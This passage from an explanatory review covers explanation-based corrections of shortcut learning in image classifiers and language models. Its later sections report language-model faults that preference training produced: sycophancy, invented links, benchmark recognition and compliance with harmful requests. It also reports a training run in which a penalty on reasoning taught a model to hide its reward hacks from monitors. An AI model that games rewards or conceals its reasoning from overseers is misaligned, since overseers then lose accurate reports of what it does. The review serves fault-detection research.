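| Regions used in training | Shifted test, HINT | Shifted test, SCR | Ordinary test, HINT | Ordinary test, SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected network) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
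| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |

Training with the wrong regions improved accuracy on the shifted test as much as training with the right ones. Both methods also lowered accuracy on the training data, and Shrestha and colleagues conclude that this reduced the networks' tendency to give common answers. They then reached 48.9% accuracy without using any regions, by training the network to give every answer a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the data.

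Using the right regions had some effect on which parts of the image the networks relied on. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests are unfair to the methods. The networks receive a list of detected objects instead of the picture, and in the paper's experiments the list contained everything relevant for only about 30% of the training questions. A network can't learn to use an object that is missing from its input. This may explain why the right regions helped so little, but not why the wrong ones helped as much. An eight-point gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped unless researchers also report the gain from a wrong one.

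CFKD does better on this kind of check. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with random judgements, the accuracy of the network for the squares fell to chance. Random labels would damage almost any network, so this test is rather easy to pass. A more informative control used the same image generator to produce extra training images without regard to the network's decisions. On three of the five datasets, these images had no effect. They raised accuracy from 51.1% to 54.9% on the squares and from 51.3% to 63.1% on the smiling faces, whereas CFKD reached 94.5% and 79.6%.

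The quality of the counterfactuals also mattered. When Bender and colleagues tried three other generators within CFKD, one left accuracy on the symmetric Camelyon17 unchanged at 55.3% and the other two lowered it. The explanations therefore seem to help, provided that the altered images show what the network responds to.

### Explanations as lessons for another model

Related research uses explanations to train a second model. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues trained "student" models to predict the outputs of a "teacher" model on text. Some students also received the teacher's attributions during training, but none received them during the test. The researchers measured the value of an attribution method by how much more accurately students trained with its attributions predicted the teacher's outputs than students trained without them. Some methods consistently helped students more than others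 did.

The design resembles δ-interpretability, with the student as the receiving model and disagreement with the teacher as the error. It measures whether a model can learn about the teacher from attributions, but not whether attributions help to correct a model's faults. If the teacher relies on a watermark, a good attribution helps the student learn to rely on it sooner.

In 2021, Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help a model get the right answers. On an artificial task they designed, a model that could look up explanations of similar cases was right more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 65% for models without explanations. The same method did not improve accuracy on three real datasets with explanations written by people. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations help only when several conditions are met together, for instance that the model can't already infer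 from the data the information in the explanation.

Later work adapted the explanations to the student. In 2022, Fernandes and colleagues trained the attribution method to maximize what students learned from it, and these students imitated the teacher better than students given standard attributions. In 2023, Saha, Hase and Bansal found that written explanations from a stronger language model improved a weaker one's answers, including on later questions without explanations. A deliberately misleading teacher could lower the student's accuracy to chance, much as the random teacher did with CFKD.

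### Better heatmaps without better networks

If a correction penalises attributions, a cleaner heatmap afterwards is weak evidence that it worked, because training directly optimises for a cleaner heatmap. For example, if the grey squares beside the digits are always either very dark or very bright, a network could respond to them with a function that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The gradient at the square would then be zero for every training image, so the penalty would be zero and the gradient heatmap clean, even though changing the square from dark to bright would still change the answer.

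Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, examined whether good heatmaps are connected to good performance. They tested several training methods, including the penalty from Ross and colleagues, that discourage a network from using anything outside a region marked by an expert. They used artificial images and chest X-rays in which the disease was correlated with the hospital or the viewing angle, and changed that correlation in the test images.

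On the artificial images, networks whose heatmaps overlapped more with the marked region also did better on the test. On the X-rays, the methods improved performance on the shifted test images, but the improvement was not strongly related to how well a network's heatmaps matched the expert's region.

Viviano and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch. They trained one network on artificial images in which they had scrambled everything outside the marked region, so it could not learn the shortcut. It did well on the test, but its heatmaps still highlighted the place where the shortcut appeared. An engineer who judged the two kinds of network by their heatmaps might have rejected the better one. The safer check is to add the shortcut to test images, or remove it, and count how many answers change.

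### What remains inside a corrected network

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, looked at single neurons before and after correction. Their "neuron spurious score" uses Grad-CAM heatmaps, drawn for one neuron at a time:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}$$

For image $j$, $b_{ij}$ marks the pixels that neuron $i$ responds to most, and $m_j$ marks the pixels of the shortcut. The score is the share of the neuron's marked pixels that fall on the shortcut, averaged over the images. If 100 pixels are marked for the neuron and 80 of them are on the shortcut, that image contributes 0.8 to the average.

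One of their datasets has photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches beside the lesion occur only in the benign class. To get a balanced test set, the researchers pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions. The other dataset has waterbirds and landbirds on matching backgrounds. These are the results for one network design:

| | Worst-group accuracy | Mean neuron spurious score |
|---|---|---|
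| Skin lesions, uncorrected | 37% | 0.40 |
| Skin lesions, DFR | 71% | 0.39 |
| Skin lesions, pruning throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |
| Birds, uncorrected | 46% | 0.45 |
| Birds, DFR | 82% | 0.42 |

DFR nearly doubled worst-group accuracy but hardly changed the average score. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR combines the existing neurons better but doesn't remove what the network learned about the shortcut. A pruning method that switches off connections in all layers reached about the same accuracy and also lowered the average score.

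The table also shows that DFR, which uses no explanations, can repair much of the damage when it has a good supply of balanced images. CFKD's large lead over DFR may therefore hold only where such images are very scarce.

A neuron that responds to the patch is harmless if the last layer gives it no influence or if other neurons cancel its effect. The score therefore shows that the network still contains information about the patch, but not that it uses this information, as with sex in the networks that Achara and colleagues tested. The shortcut could return if someone later retrains the last layer on new data with the old correlation.

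Removing the information can also do harm. When Le and colleagues pruned the parts of the network that handled the patches, accuracy rose from 37% to 45% on malignant lesions with a patch but fell from 57% to 49% on those without one. The pruned parts had evidently also helped the network recognise cancer. Switching off only the last-layer neurons with scores above 0.7 was a much milder intervention, and it raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%.

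Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, explain a similar tradeoff mathematically for penalties on a model's weights. Suppose a proper cue and a shortcut always agree in the training data, and their weights $a$ and $b$ must add up to 1. A penalty on $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when both are 0.5, so the shortcut gets half the weight that should all go to the proper cue. A penalty on $|a| + |b|$ is the same whenever neither weight is negative, so the model may put all the weight on the shortcut.

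These penalties fail because they contain no information about which cue is the bad one. A mask or a concept vector can supply that information, which is the best theoretical argument for using explanations in a correction. But in Delzer and Bender's trial, the concept vector often had to come from only eight images of a rare group, and a vector fitted to so few images may point partly towards the proper cue.

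### Ordinary tests, rare groups and new sites

A successful correction often lowers accuracy on an ordinary test. Suppose correcting the imaginary watermark network changes its accuracy from 100% to 94% in the two common groups and from 0% to 80% in the two rare ones. Average group accuracy rises from 50% to 87%, but accuracy on the original mix of images, where the rare groups make up 2%, falls from 98% to about 93.7%. The corrected network has higher overall accuracy only when the rare groups make up more than about 7% of the images.

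Real corrections show the same pattern. The question-answering networks lost at least three points on the ordinary test in almost every condition. With DFR, average accuracy on the skin lesions fell from 85% to 79% while worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 71%, so an engineer who chose between versions by average accuracy would have kept the faulty network.

Most of the gains reported here are on rare groups. These are the gains that matter if the faulty network fails particular patients, such as those with a malignant lesion next to a coloured patch, but they don't show that the corrected network will work in a new place. The Camelyon17 tests used images from the same two hospitals as the training data, in a different mix. Images from a third hospital may have another tint, and possibly different shortcuts that nobody has looked for.

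In 2020, researchers trained a pneumonia network to ignore the direction of the X-ray beam, and its performance improved at an outside hospital. However, that correction targeted a known variable and did not need a heatmap. Camelyon17 would allow a direct test of corrections based on explanations, because the full dataset has images from hospitals that Delzer and Bender left out.

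## Tracing a language model's faults to its training data

Language models pick up many of their habits late in training, when developers train them on examples of better and worse answers. Each example in a preference dataset is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model to make chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. If the chosen answers tend to contain more emojis, the model may learn to write emojis, a shortcut much like a watermark on smiling faces.

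Most investigators in the audits of planted behaviours could examine only the finished model. Developers also have the training data, so they can look there for the cause of a fault and perhaps remove that cause before training. But nobody can read hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers.

### Reading preference pairs before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to predict what a model will learn from a preference dataset. They work at Goodfire, which sells the tool as part of a platform called Silico.

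Their method builds on a standard result about rewards. If training maximises a reward $r$ but penalises the model for moving far from where it started, the best possible new model is

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the original. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally probable under the original model, but the reward is 0.5 higher for the one that includes a link. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the new model is about 7.4 times as likely to give the answer with the link as the other. If the reward is a sum of separate parts for accuracy, tone and links, each part multiplies the probability by its own factor. An engineer who can identify the part for links could therefore, in principle, remove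 it without changing the others.

To find such parts, Bhalla and colleagues ran their autoencoder on Dolci, an open dataset with about 260,000 preference pairs, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet been through DPO. They grouped latents that tend to fire together into 814 clusters, because one behaviour often involves many latents. They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the content of both answers, ignoring which answer was chosen. Sorting by that choice would have made a later test for differences between chosen and rejected answers circular.

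Each pair then gets a score for each cluster of latents:

$$u = \frac{n_{\text{chosen}} - n_{\text{rejected}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of latents in the cluster, and the other two terms count how many of them fire on more than 1% of the tokens in each answer. If 9 of 20 latents pass this threshold in the chosen answer and 3 in the rejected one, the score is 0.3. The method compares the average score within a group of pairs with the average over all other pairs. This removes differences found across the whole dataset, such as those that arise because chosen answers are longer and give every latent more chances to fire. Bhalla and colleagues keep only the differences with the same sign in both halves of the data, and a person then inspects examples from the top of the list.

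A second version of the method first selects the prompts that most strongly activate a cluster, such as questions about speculative physics, then measures how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. This can reveal habits that the model would learn only in one narrow context.

### What the R² of 0.9 predicts

After making their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They had the model answer prompts from the dataset before and after training, and measured how much the activity of each cluster changed. The predicted and actual changes agreed with an $R^2$ of 0.9 for the first version of the method and 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. They had expected the second figure to be lower because many of the prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data.

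An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive, but it is narrower than it sounds. It shows that clusters favoured in the chosen answers mostly became more active after training, which is what DPO is designed to achieve. It does not mean that the method finds 90% of faults, or that it predicts how the model will behave on prompts unlike those in the dataset. The same autoencoder also supplied both the prediction and the measurement, so a habit that its latents don't represent would be missing from both. (It accounted for 83% of the variance in the model's activations on the Dolci data.)

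The 0.9 figure would be easier to judge against a simple baseline, such as counts of emojis, bold text and refusals in the chosen and rejected answers. Those counts would also predict some of what DPO changes, and it's hard to know how much of the 0.9 comes from such obvious features.

### Faults in 260,000 pairs

The list of faults is better evidence, because Bhalla and colleagues checked those by looking at what the trained model wrote. Some groups of pairs rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Goodfire's announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, says many of these requests were presented as fiction. In one, the user asks a "rogue AI" in an invented world to find a drug dealer. The chosen answer complies, while the rejected one refuses.

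Standard safety tests confirmed that the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. Part of this change was a general fall in refusals, since the model also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement. The pattern held for four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The largest was trained on a different preference dataset, from the Tulu 3 project, so the problem isn't limited to Dolci.

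The version that starts from prompts revealed stranger behaviors. After DPO, the model praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although its general tendency to flatter barely changed. It became better at naming the benchmark a test question came from, which makes its test scores less trustworthy. When people asked for help with sensitive subjects, it offered more links, almost all of them invented. It also wrote enthusiastic fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas until the fish die, because the chosen answers in the training data contained such stories and the rejected ones were polite refusals.

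The best argument for the method is that it found the fish problem, which nobody would have written a test for. The blue strips around the aeroplanes were also found only because a program grouped similar cases together. The safety problem is a weaker argument, since any developer who ran a common safety test before and after DPO would have noticed it. In that case, the method helped by identifying the pairs responsible.

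### Removing a planted fault

Bhalla and colleagues tried four kinds of correction, all of which they apply during training:

| Correction | What it does |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes the examples or words that express the unwanted concept |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then drops the instruction after training |
| Steering | Adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training |
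| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for the concept from the reward |

Inoculation prompting and steering look backwards at first, because they encourage the bad behaviour. The idea is that if the instruction already accounts for the emojis in the chosen answers, the model has less reason to change its general habits in order to produce them. Reward shaping is more direct:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

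where $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In the example with the link, a correction of 0.5 would cancel the whole advantage.

To test these corrections on a known fault, the researchers rewrote about 5% of the training data so that the better answers had a peculiar trait: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence or avoiding conflict. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to ordinary test questions. All four corrections reduced this substantially. They generally worked on the other traits too, but filtering out individual words was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, presumably because these are spread over a whole answer rather than tied to specific words.

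Goodfire's goblin experiment supports its claim that its method can fix a known fault, but not its claim that the method can find one. Bhalla and colleagues built the direction for each trait from a separate set of answers with and without that trait, so they already knew what to correct. A test of discovery would involve giving the altered dataset to someone who didn't know about the goblins and measuring how long they took to notice them. A list of unusually common words would probably be enough to reveal the goblins.

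### What the corrections achieved on real faults

The results are more mixed for faults that were already in the data:

| Fault after DPO | Effect of correction |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Reward shaping raised refusals fairly consistently across the four models |
| Inventing links on sensitive subjects | Fewer links, but still more than before DPO |
| Praising nonsensical physics | Lower on average, not statistically reliable |
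| Writing the fan fiction | Lower on average, not statistically reliable |
| Naming the source of a test question | Lower on average, not statistically reliable |

For safety, only reward shaping came close to doing everything the researchers wanted. It usually made the model refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in general performance. Inoculation prompting produced no consistent improvement, so they dropped it from this experiment. Goodfire says that safety and performance both improved, which is fair when the comparison is with the model before DPO. Compared with ordinary DPO, however, a strong correction can reduce performance somewhat, and the engineer has to choose a value of $\lambda$.

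Reward shaping can also push refusals above the level the data would produce. Bhalla and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage, but it makes it harder to tell how much the explanation helped. Part of the improvement may come from rewarding refusals, which a developer could do without finding the group of fictional drug dealers. A control with the extra reward but without the diagnosis would separate the two effects, like the control with the wrong image regions in the visual question answering experiments.

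The last four faults in the table were hard to correct, even though the researchers reported only the best correction for each. Goodfire acknowledges that it could not fully remove the invented links or the flattery about physics. For the fan fiction, the researchers removed matching examples from the preference data, but DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the data from the earlier round of training. Cleaning one dataset may therefore not be enough if the model has already learned the behaviour from another.

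Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that faults such as flattery about physics are hard to remove because they combine several concepts. The engineer wants to remove the flattery but keep the physics and ordinary politeness. When the researchers tried to reduce one formatting feature, such as bold text, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emojis. Corrections based on autoencoder latents had fewer of these side effects but removed less of the unwanted formatting. These results are easy to trust because a simple text search can count bold words before and after the correction.

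### Whether a language model could have read the data instead

The obvious alternative is to have a capable language model read the pairs and list what the chosen answers have in common. Goodfire argues that this reader would have to guess what the trained model will learn, while its own method measures the concepts the model uses. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the announcement includes no test of it, and the paper's main validation compares the method's predictions with the trained model rather than with a reader's predictions.

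The method already depends on a language model, since GPT-5 mini reads and describes samples from each group after the autoencoder sorts the data. It would be useful to compare it with a method that keeps the same reader but sorts the data more simply, such as by ordinary text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning). Goodfire objects that embeddings mix topic, tone and format. This might well matter for a fault like flattery that occurs only in answers about physics, but either method would probably find the fish, since the stories are so alike.

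Jiang, Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Interpretable embeddings with sparse autoencoders* (December 2025). They represented texts by their active latents and used these to find differences between datasets and unexpected correlations within them. The latents revealed larger differences than language models did, at between an eighth and half of the cost, and identified biases more reliably. In one case study, they traced an odd phrase learned by Tulu 3, an open language model, to its training data.

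This is the best evidence for using an autoencoder to read data, though the general comparison doesn't show that a language model would have missed the Tulu 3 phrase. The cost advantage also depends on prices and models from 2025. A phrase is an easy case for any method, because once someone suspects the phrase, a text search will find every example.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined what such findings are useful for, in models trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and form alliances. It used autoencoder latents and summaries written by a language model to look for changes in behaviour during training. Its findings include role-playing, switching between languages, bugs in the game environment, and a surprising way of gaming the reward.

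According to an automatic test, 90% of the grouped latents tracked a real change. Yet in two studies with people, even latents that seemed interesting and helpful could be worse than useless, as could most of the language model's hypotheses. A smaller set of hypotheses from the autoencoder did help with prediction. When the researchers added findings to an untrained agent's instructions, its score rose by 14.2%.

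The disagreement between these tests matters for debugging because a statistical test can confirm that a latent became more active without anyone learning what to do about it. Similarly, some image heatmaps had good deletion scores but did not help people predict what the network would do. The agent's better score is evidence that some findings contained useful information about playing the game. It does not show whether such findings help repair a model, because the researchers passed on successful habits rather than removing faulty ones.

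### From a bad answer back to a latent

Developers often notice a fault only after training. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a method they developed at OpenAI for such cases. It searches for the latents that made a model give a bad answer instead of a good one.

The natural experiment would be to set one latent's contribution to its average value and measure how much less probable the bad answer becomes. With an autoencoder of about two million latents, that would take about two million runs for each answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate the effect of every latent from a gradient instead:

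$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the activations. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$. The formula is again gradient times input, with the average activation as the baseline and latents in place of pixels.

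Suppose the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit of movement along a latent's direction, and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction. The attribution is then 0.6, so setting the latent to its average should raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the answer about 45% less probable. But the latent may just help the model write English, so the researchers also calculate the attribution for a good answer to the same prompt and subtract it. If the good answer gets 0.5, the difference is only 0.1, and the latent has little to do with the fault. They average these differences over many prompts and keep the 100 latents with the highest averages.

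The first case study used a model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information and that had come to misbehave much more generally. From 35 pairs of good and bad answers, the method selected latents associated with words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". The second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The same latent ranked first in both. It responds most to heated political writing, and the researchers call it the "provocative" feature.

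They tested the selected latents by steering. Suppressing many of them made the faulty models behave better, and adding them to a sound model made it behave worse. The provocative latent had the largest effect, raising the rate of misaligned answers by 53% and the rate of undesirable endorsements by 40%.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared attribution with an older method, which chooses latents by how much their activations differ between the faulty model and a sound one. The 100 latents chosen by attribution included more that could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The researchers find this unsurprising because attribution, unlike an activation difference, estimates a latent's causal effect. Attribution is also more practical because selecting the latents doesn't require a second model. Like other gradient-based methods, though, it can give a score near zero to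 a latent that matters a lot.

The steering results are good evidence about cause. Suppressing the latent in the faulty model is a more relevant test than adding it to a sound one, which shows that the latent can produce bad behaviour but doesn't prove that it did so in the faulty model. Steering does not repair a model, because it leaves the weights unchanged and the fault returns when the steering stops. Permanent steering would be a kind of correction, but an engineer would need to know its other effects before recommending it, since a provocative latent is presumably useful for tasks such as writing a villain's speech.

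Another limitation is that the method connects a bad answer to a latent but not to the training examples that made the model rely on that latent. Someone would still have to find those examples. In the first case study, the researchers already knew the source because they had supplied the bad health advice themselves. An engineer could search other datasets for examples that strongly activate the latent, then remove them and retrain.

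The researchers also did not compare their latents with a language model's conclusions from reading the answers. Given 35 pairs, a good model might well describe the bad answers as angry and extreme. But reading the answers could not reveal whether a single direction in the activations drives both faults, which was the more interesting discovery.

### A penalty on written reasoning

The simplest way to look for faults in a language model is often to read the reasoning it writes before an answer, or have another model read it. A natural next step seems to be to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

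Google did this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts in question are reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes only the given tests. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

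| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 of them unmentioned. If shortcuts increased in line with the signs of hacking, it took 126 by the end and left about 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop therefore probably reflects the model saying less about each shortcut as well as leaving more of them unmentioned.

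The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, and the model kept mentioning hacking about as often. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional hacking, because training on a flawed grader can encourage hacking even without a penalty.

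Suppose a model earns a reward of 1.0 for a solution that uses a shortcut and 0.3 for one that doesn't, and loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. It then earns 0.5 for taking the shortcut openly, 1.0 for taking it silently, and 0.3 for working honestly. The penalty makes hiding the shortcut more rewarding than mentioning it, but honest work still earns the least. To correct the model, the developer has to change the reward for the shortcut itself, for instance by adding tests that the shortcut solution fails.

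Penalties on image heatmaps can fail for the same reason. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar problem with steering. When they added the refusal direction while training the model on answers that complied with harmful requests, the finished model responded less to that direction, and its safety did not improve much. Steering on the rejected answers worked better.

Reward shaping avoids this problem if a frozen copy of the original model scores the answers. The model in training can't improve its score by hiding a concept from the autoencoder, because its own activations don't affect the score. Reward shaping changes which answers training favors, whereas Google's penalty changed which explanation of an answer it favored.

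Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Avoiding the penalty keeps the reasoning more informative but doesn't guarantee that it is complete, since the reasoning didn't mention 11.2% of the hacks even at the start. Google could count the unmentioned hacks only because the solutions themselves contained signs of hacking. To check whether a correction has worked, a developer needs similar evidence that the training did not reward the model for changing.
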